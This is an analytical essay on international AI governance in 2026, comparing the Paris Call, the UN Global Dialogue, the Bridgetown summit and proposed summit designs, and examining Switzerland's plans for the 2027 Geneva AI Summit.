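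The United States joins other small coalitions when the subject suits it. On 16 November, a week after the Paris Call, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. They committed to protecting the sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains behind AI, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). The declaration mainly protects AI from outsiders. It could reduce catastrophic risk a little, because people who obtain a stolen model may remove its safeguards, but it does not limit what developers build.

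### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was at the other extreme, open to all 193 member states. The General Assembly had set it up to discuss AI governance, not to negotiate rules. Its programme included safety, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, helped lead the work on safe and secure AI. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

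António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because it would mean that at most 82 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in earlier talks, and about 118 had attended the New Delhi summit in February. He may have meant earlier negotiations on AI governance, or smaller groups such as the G7. Still, many countries were probably new to detailed talks.

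According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), Guterres welcomed both the Norwegian and Finnish call and a brief on loss of human control that the UN panel of scientists published in September. He also repeated the leaders' idea of an international institution. Norway and Finland launched their call at the UN, addressed part of it to UN members and got the Secretary-General's support within a day, so the small coalition and the UN were not competing over the issue.

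### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, hosted by Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley. Three days earlier, UN News reported that about 150 participants were expected, some of them online. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* gives a figure of more than 250, citing UN information. Expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior US diplomat, Chinese experts, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda.

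The organisers planned one roundtable on risk management, including how to evaluate models, learn from incidents and prepare for emergencies, and another on access, inclusion and languages. Half of the discussion was therefore about risk, compared with one of seven working groups at New Delhi, although not all of it concerned frontier AI. Gill told Goldberg that he wanted a "broader view of AI risks", because harm can arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

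Widening the agenda in this way worries safety advocates because it takes time from loss of control to discuss problems such as medical software that fails in an unfamiliar language. But the two subjects overlap more than they did in New Delhi. A country that can evaluate a medical system has some of the staff and equipment it needs to examine a more dangerous model, and a system for reporting incidents can serve both.

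Barbados's own argument for hosting, as Gill summarised it, was that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape decisions about it, not just adapt to choices made elsewhere. Mottley is well known for making a similar case about climate change. She said in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to give their perspective on rules that affect them.

Gill illustrated how exposed they are with figures from the World Bank's World Development Report. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six in total. Barbados is not a low-income country, but it also relies on foreign-built systems that it can't easily inspect.

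Mottley thought that a frontier laboratory should have to pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reported. She also wanted a "kill switch" to be a condition of sale, so that her government, as a buyer, could block the laboratory's models in an emergency.

Under the Paris Call the developer holds the switch, whereas under her proposal the buyer does. A developer may hesitate to stop a profitable service because of a failure in one small market, but that market's government has good reason to stop it. The buyer's switch would not stop an agent that attacks Barbados from abroad, because Barbados would not have bought that agent's services. Liability would matter more in such cases, and the signatories in Paris had only recognised a need for clearer rules on cross-border damage.

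This is a good example of what exposed countries can add to a discussion of frontier risk. Mottley stayed on the subject and raised a safeguard that the Paris signatories had left out. It is less clear that she influenced anything, since neither the switch nor the liability rule is among the proposals that Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes as coming out of the summit.

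No negotiated outcome was planned. The hosts instead issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

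The title of the Call puts safety first, but its most concrete requests, as Xinhua reports them, concern money and computing power. Mottley's speech had a similar balance, with calls for investment in local infrastructure, data and training, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Berliner Zeitung describes the Call as a political appeal without firm funding, and no donors have been named for the global fund that Guterres wants to start with about $3 billion.

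Guterres was more specific about risk, asking member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with common approaches to testing, transparency about serious incidents, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill stressed that countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. The proposal resembles what the Norwegian and Finnish leaders had asked for, but lacks their trigger for calling governments together.

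Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the request with eleven months to go. The UN will hold its second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, and G20 leaders will meet in Manchester that December. Governments could take up the framework at any of these meetings, but each has a different host, and no host has to put it on the agenda.

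### How the formats compare

| Initiative in 2026 | Who took part | Who could shape the text | What it covers on catastrophic risk | United States and China | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September | 20 states and the European Commission, later 32 and the Commission | Norway and Finland, perhaps with the first signatories | Human control, testing before release, thresholds still to be set | Neither signed at launch | Open to more signatures; no deadline |
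| Paris Call, November | About 50 people; later 18 leaders and 11 "AI leaders" signed | The French hosts, probably with the first governments and companies | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, shutdown | The US took part without signing; China did not sign | Open to more signatures; no timetable |
| US–China dialogue, September | Two governments | Both | A channel for AI incidents | Both | Another exchange planned by November |
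| UN Global Dialogue, July | Open to all 193 UN members | A discussion, with no declaration to sign | Safe and secure AI was one subject | Both could attend as members | New York, May 2027 |
| Bridgetown summit, November | 150 to 250 people, by different counts | The hosts | One of two roundtables, which also covered lesser risks | A US diplomat and Chinese experts expected | A framework within a year, if states agree |

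The Norwegian and Finnish call is the clearest evidence that broad participation and a narrow focus are compatible. It covers a single subject, and more states signed it than signed the Bletchley Declaration. Some of these states are poor, and most have no frontier developer. Safety advocates could object that agreement was easy because the signatories were self-selected and promised almost nothing, but the Bletchley Declaration was also voluntary, and they regard it as a success.

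The larger meetings give a more mixed result. Safety kept a clear place in Bridgetown, and the hosts did not treat it as an embarrassment, as the French organisers had in 2025. But access to computing power took up much of the Call to Action. Nobody had to negotiate the text, so it is unclear whether strong language on frontier risk would survive bargaining among 193 states. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons give reason for doubt. After years of discussion, governments agreed shortly before the Bridgetown summit only to keep talking until 2028.

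Small groups did not always produce stronger language either. The Paris Call had fewer signatories than the Norwegian and Finnish call and covered more dangers, but its promises on testing were weaker. The presence of companies explains that difference better than the number of states does.

Small groups and large meetings both paid more attention to frontier risk within nine months of a New Delhi declaration that hardly touched on it. The number of countries interested in AI had not fallen, but agents had broken into real systems, which gave governments with no AI industry a reason to care about what happens inside a developer's laboratory. If the incidents stop, these governments may lose interest in both small and large meetings.

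Neither format solved the problem of the United States and China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued after the 2025 summit that the United States would accept a narrow agenda more easily than a broad one. The Paris Call was a fair test of this, since the agenda was narrow, the meeting was small and an American cabinet member took part, but the United States still did not sign. It did sign the New Delhi Declaration, which covered many other subjects and set no limits on developers. Its choices in 2026 seem to have depended more on what a text might require of American companies than on how many countries took part.

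## Summit designs that try to keep both breadth and focus

The Norwegian, Finnish and French calls of 2026 were separate from the AI summit series, in which each host still chooses the themes, invites the guests and leads the drafting. Several groups of researchers want to change the series itself by taking some of these choices away from the host, but they disagree about which ones and who should make them instead.

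### A core group and a wider group

The most detailed plan comes from Velasco and colleagues, in a memo from just before the Paris summit. They would divide every summit into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI, defined as systems at least as capable as the best ones of the day, including cross-border risks and ways to bring national rules closer together. The second would cover how advanced AI can serve the public interest. They advise governments to focus their political declarations on the first track, so that the text that draws the most attention would be about governing advanced AI.

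A core group of states would run the advanced AI track. The suggested membership criteria are a country's AI capabilities, legal power over frontier developers, concentration of experts and regulation of AI. The memo names 16 possible members: seven from Europe (the EU itself, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands), six from Asia (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), and the United States, Canada and Australia. Leading AI companies would join them, as observers if only states can be members. Other countries would take part in the public benefit track if the host invited them or the core group proposed them.

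Hosts would give up several of their present powers. The core group would choose each host two years ahead by voting on bids from its members, and hosting would rotate among regions. The previous, current and next hosts, known as a troika, would work together on a multi-year roadmap. This arrangement is modeled on the European Union, where three countries with consecutive presidencies plan their 18 months together. A committee of core members would set the agenda for advanced AI, and the host would set only the public benefit agenda. Between the annual summits, the core group would hold a smaller meeting to review the science and the progress on earlier promises.

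The plan by Velasco and colleagues deals well with the complaint that new topics take time from frontier AI. Under it, the French organisers could have invited as many countries as they liked to discuss culture and jobs, and ministers from the core group would still have had a session on risk thresholds. But it leaves hosts the final say over what their summit delivers, so France could have held that session and published nothing from it.

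A smaller group helps less with unwilling governments. In the made-up example where every state can veto the text, cutting the group from 28 states to 16 raises the rule's expected strictness only from 0.03 to 0.06. The core group would include both the United States and China, and either could still refuse.

### Who would be left outside

The list of 16 includes the EU and five of its members but no country in Africa or Latin America. Thirteen of the 28 participants that the British government invited to Bletchley would be left out of the talks on advanced AI, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Kenya's omission is odd because it belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, and the other eight countries in that network are all on the list.

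The rule for choosing hosts also conflicts with the list of core members. Velasco and colleagues want the summit to rotate among regions, but only core members could bid to host, so Africa and Latin America would have no candidate. They also recommend neutral venues so that the main AI powers will attend, but Switzerland, an obvious neutral venue, isn't on the list and could not have hosted the 2027 summit under this rule.

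People in countries outside the core group would get a say on the benefits of advanced AI but not on the risks, although a catastrophe would affect them too. Velasco and colleagues reply that poorer countries already take part in global institutions that deal with AI in general. That reply is hard to reconcile with their main argument for the summit series, that no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems. If that was true, governments outside the core group had nowhere else to raise the risks of those systems. The UN's Global Dialogue has since given them a place to discuss these risks, but not to negotiate.

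The advanced AI track assigns places to the leading companies but not to civil society groups. The memo justifies the companies' seats on the grounds that they build the systems. Two of its 30 authors listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, though authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. This arrangement is unlikely to reassure a campaign group worried about regulatory capture.

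Summits could give a few guest countries a full seat in the advanced AI track. Adding three states to the 16, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, would lower the expected rule in the example from 0.06 to 0.05, a small reduction in exchange for including them. The core group could also publish its draft and let other countries comment before anyone signs. Either change would slow the core group a little but would not turn it back into a meeting about AI in general.

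### Mixed rooms instead of separate ones

The Global Network Initiative and its co-authors want outside groups to work in the same meetings as governments and companies, rather than in a separate programme. The host would then lose its easiest way of looking open, which is to give outsiders hundreds of side events and carry on negotiating elsewhere.

Mixing different kinds of participants does not by itself keep a summit focused on catastrophic risk. A mixed group that can set its own agenda will probably add topics, as the public and the experts did in the French consultations. Some discussions also need to be private, for instance when a safety institute explains how it got a model to give advice about a pathogen. Developers would also have more staff and better information than the charities in the same meetings, so a badly run mixed track might increase the developers' influence.

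A host could still combine mixed tracks with Velasco and colleagues' main idea by reserving a track for frontier risk and filling it with officials, developers, biosecurity researchers, trade unionists, and regulators from countries that have no AI industry. Vikberg's study of international organisations is mildly encouraging, because such a track would have few outsiders and let them participate actively.

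The Paris working groups came close to this model, but they covered many subjects, and officials wrote the leaders' statement separately. Members of a mixed group need to help draft the statement, or at least receive a published answer to their proposals. Otherwise they can work for months and find none of their work in the final text.

### Smaller meetings first

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House in the week of the New Delhi summit, argued that the event was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It favoured having experts or neighbouring countries develop solutions in small meetings, test them, and take them to the large gatherings once they had support. It named Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland as states that could champion such work. Its examples of this work included technical standards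 for AI safety and a campaign by civil society groups for "red lines" on unacceptable risks such as bioterrorism.

This design doesn't change the host's powers but makes the summit's job easier, because ministers who can't negotiate a testing standard in two days may be able to endorse one that engineers have already tried out. The Norwegian and Finnish call followed a similar path in 2026, as more governments signed after the launch. The two countries didn't launch it at an AI summit, which suggests that a good proposal may not need the summit series.

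Regional meetings could also reduce the number of separate positions in a negotiation, but only if the regions do not decide by unanimity. Suppose the 28 states of the earlier example met in four regional groups of seven, and each group adopted the strictest rule a majority of its members would accept. The lowest of the four regional positions would average about 0.33, roughly ten times stricter than the rule all 28 would accept. If every state kept a veto inside its own region, the result would fall back to 0.03. Governments rarely let their neighbours outvote them on security, so the lower figure is more realistic for weapons and loss of control.

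Someone also has to choose the members of each small meeting, and Chatham House itself warned that these meetings could reproduce the inequalities of power that make AI governance so hard. Summit hosts don't have to take up the meetings' results, just as France didn't have to take up Seoul's risk thresholds.

### Panels of experts

A host can also leave the question of how dangerous AI is to scientists whom many governments helped choose. Two such panels exist. One works on the International AI Safety Report, which is led by Yoshua Bengio and grew out of the Bletchley summit. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. These members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it.

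The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI selects its members through a more formal procedure, which the General Assembly set out in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. Anyone could apply through an open call. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 people, taking regional and gender balance into account, and the General Assembly appointed them. Governments can therefore reject the list, but they do not send delegates. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

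The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI and its risks. The UN panel has a broader remit, covering the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general apart from military uses, and a broader method of selection. In September 2026 it nonetheless published a brief on loss of human control, which is weak evidence that breadth alone does not push catastrophic risk aside. It is only one brief, and the subject was hard to avoid after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer.

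The International AI Safety Report also kept catastrophic risk in view when the summits did not. Its 2026 edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, and Chatham House summarized the scientists' message as a warning that real-world evidence for severe risks, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, was growing. The declaration that governments signed that month contained no such warning. A safety report would be expected to cover the gravest dangers, so this is weak evidence that large groups can stay focused on them. It is better evidence that independence helps, because the writers did not need the host's permission to continue.

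When a scientific panel describes the danger instead of the host, the host still controls everything else about the summit. In Paris, for example, the organisers moved the International AI Safety Report to a side event. Chatham House has argued that science-led bodies build trust across political divides, but it also notes that the United States did not back the report. Scientists also can't settle how much risk is acceptable, so governments still need another kind of meeting for that.

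### Records and a permanent office

None of these designs works for long unless someone keeps track of what governments and companies promised. Velasco and colleagues compare three ways of running the series between summits. The host could do almost everything, with a small working group, as in the G7. A small permanent team could work alongside staff whom each host appoints. Or an independent secretariat with its own budget could run the series, perhaps inside an international organisation.

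They recommend the small permanent team, which could grow if the series does. An independent secretariat would provide the most continuity, but governments would have to fund it and agree on its powers and location. The OECD is an obvious home, but China is not a member and might not trust it. Any country that houses the secretariat may gain influence over the series.

The office's most useful job would be to keep a public list of every promise, showing who made it, the deadline and the evidence so far. At the Paris summit, such a list would have had to show the work on risk thresholds as unfinished. METR and the Midas Project checked the companies' Seoul safety frameworks in this way without any official status, so the task is feasible. But an office that gets half its staff from the host may hesitate to publish an entry that embarrasses the host.

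Velasco and colleagues think the bigger obstacle is political will. Presidents and prime ministers have put money and prestige into the summits partly because they could shape the events to suit their own countries. A host with a fixed agenda and a permanent team monitoring it might put in less of both. This worry is fair, but it applies less to a list of past promises than to a binding agenda, because a list leaves the host free to choose the summit's themes.

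### How Switzerland came to host, and what it wants

*Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal Swiss government papers that later became public, explains how the summit's host is chosen. The papers come from UVEK, the department for the environment, transport, energy and communications, and EDA, the department of foreign affairs. In June 2025 the departments wrote that there was no formal process for choosing a host, but that the previous, current and next hosts had begun to act as a kind of troika. Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, had signalled Swiss interest at Bletchley and again in Paris. A later paper in the set lists India's official agreement as still outstanding, so in practice the current host had a say over its successor.

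One part of Velasco and colleagues' plan, cooperation between hosts, already exists informally. In New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). In October he also promised continuity with the Indian summit, giving the example of a network that spreads access to computing power and AI research, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Cooperation between hosts preserves the previous host's priorities, which in 2026 were access and growth. The same arrangement in 2024 would have helped to preserve the work on risk thresholds.

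UVEK and EDA gave five aims for the summit. Three were to promote Swiss AI research and business, present Switzerland as a bridge-builder between rival powers, and protect Geneva's position as a home for international organisations. The other two were to put AI at the service of international law and the public good, and to encourage Swiss firms and public bodies to use it. They wrote about unequal access to computing power and about discriminatory systems, but catastrophic risk is not among the aims. The aims resemble the industrial motives behind the Paris summit, with more attention to human rights.

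Because of its aim for Geneva, Switzerland could look after the summit series better than earlier hosts did. The departments feared that the UN's headquarters would draw digital policy to New York and that Gulf states would attract international bodies away. A lasting process based in Geneva would help to prevent both. In July 2026, Rösti said he wanted the summit to establish stable processes for international dialogue, NDTV reported. Here too, an office might favour the country that houses it.

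The official theme of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the plans included a focus on human rights, which the 2026 document does not name.

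The priority on trust could include catastrophic risk, but the English text covers only the use of AI, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their systems. A German summary by the Swiss news agency AWP (cash.ch, *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*) mentions development as well as use, so the English wording may be an accident. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, adds that the framework should stay flexible enough to account for new developments.

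### Ministers, money and the crowd next door

The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the research organisation CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its Delegate for the summit. She will coordinate the preparations, help shape the programme and recruit senior participants. The published plans do not extend her role beyond the summit.

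Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government, to save money. UVEK and EDA expected that inviting heads of government would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. They budgeted about 5 million Swiss francs for a ministerial summit, compared with an estimated 43 million for Bletchley and €13 million for Paris before security costs. By August 2026 the estimate for the main event had risen to about 6 million.

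The departments cited Seoul as a precedent for a ministerial summit, although leaders held a session there too. But the ministers in Seoul wrote the most precise language on catastrophic risk in the series, so a ministerial summit may suit the subject. However, a minister for digital affairs can't promise that a security service will share what it knows about a dangerous model. The papers conceded that the summits with heads of government in Britain and France had attracted far more attention than the one in Seoul.

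The Federal Council ruled out extra money from the general budget, so the plan depended on outside contributions. By the time of the later paper, the departments had collected pledges of 2.5 million francs, half of the original budget, from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society institutions. They required donors to have a connection to Switzerland.

In August the Swiss Federal Council promised that sponsors would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. That promise is easier to keep for the ministers' meeting than for the events around it. For example, in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, digitalswitzerland, a Swiss association for the digital economy, describes itself as an official partner, and it is planning a major side event.

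Because the budget was so small, the departments decided to concentrate on the core summit and let others run the wider programme. The main partner is the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, whose annual AI for Good summit draws more than 5,000 people to Geneva. The two summits will run back to back. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists a third event alongside them, a symposium on participatory AI research called PAIRS.

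Geneva will have a small official meeting and a large gathering next door, somewhat like a two-track summit. But Velasco and colleagues would divide the meetings by subject, with frontier risk in the smaller one, whereas the Swiss divide them mostly by rank. The ministers' agenda will include both priorities, so an official could spend the two days on prosperity and still be satisfied with the meeting.

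Everyone else will most likely take part through the preparations. At the UN dialogue in July, Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The organisers have invited governments, businesses, researchers and civil society to a series of consultations and themed events called "Road to Geneva". One approved event, described in C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), was a conference in November on how middle-sized powers could depend less on American and Chinese AI.

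An early consultation was narrower. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) describes an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. About 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. The roundtable took place more than four months before the government fixed the priorities, so participants at least had a chance to influence them. The wider consultation before Bletchley came too late for that.

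| Proposed design feature | Swiss plans published by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate track for advanced AI | None; safe use is part of one of the two priorities |
| Core group chosen by AI capability | None; the hosts are inviting mainly ministers responsible for AI |
| Cooperation between successive hosts | Informal, with India and the United Arab Emirates |
| Permanent office | None; a Delegate and federal staff for this summit |
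| Public tracking of earlier promises | None |
| Mixed participation | In consultations and preparatory events, with no stated part in drafting |
| Smaller meetings first | Yes, on themes that the organisers approve |
| Formal role for an expert panel | None |

### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

In early October 2026, members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that they thought being a good host was not enough, and wanted more resources and an explicit target so that the hosts would work towards verifiable results. Rösti had previously said that regulation should be minimal to avoid holding back innovation.

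According to cash.ch, their motions would instruct the government to seek internationally agreed minimum standards at Geneva for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The standards should depend on a model's capabilities and possible effects. The government would also have to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. This comes close to the unfinished work on risk thresholds from Seoul.

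The Federal Council said it was willing to accept these motions but did not give its reasons. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the Council rejected a more demanding motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues. They wanted the government to use the Geneva summit to start a process towards a legally binding agreement on severe risks. The government evidently prefers to look for common standards without asking other ministers to begin treaty talks, which might have kept the United States away.

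Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who supported the cross-party motions, thinks the government has grown more ambitious after initial hesitation. In his Inside IT column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, he points out that developers still largely test their own models. He proposes that the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity become an independent checking body for AI, much as the Spiez Laboratory is for chemical and biological agents. The institute could then take part in evaluations after the summit, whoever hosts the next one.

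In its commentary *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, Digital Watch blames "alarmist narratives", among other fears, for shaking public confidence, and hopes the summit will move beyond polarised debates about doom. The hosts can satisfy both this wish and the motions only if they treat extreme risk as a matter of tests and standards, which is roughly what the motions call for.

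The motions would limit a host's freedom in a way that none of the summit designs does. No rule of the series requires a host to continue its predecessors' work on catastrophic risk, but a host's own parliament can. The instruction would become binding only if the National Council and then the upper house, the Council of States, approved it, and it would require the government to pursue the standards, not necessarily to obtain them. Not every host's parliament has this power. In the United Arab Emirates, the host of the 2028 summit, the Federal National Council only advises the government and could not give it the same instruction.
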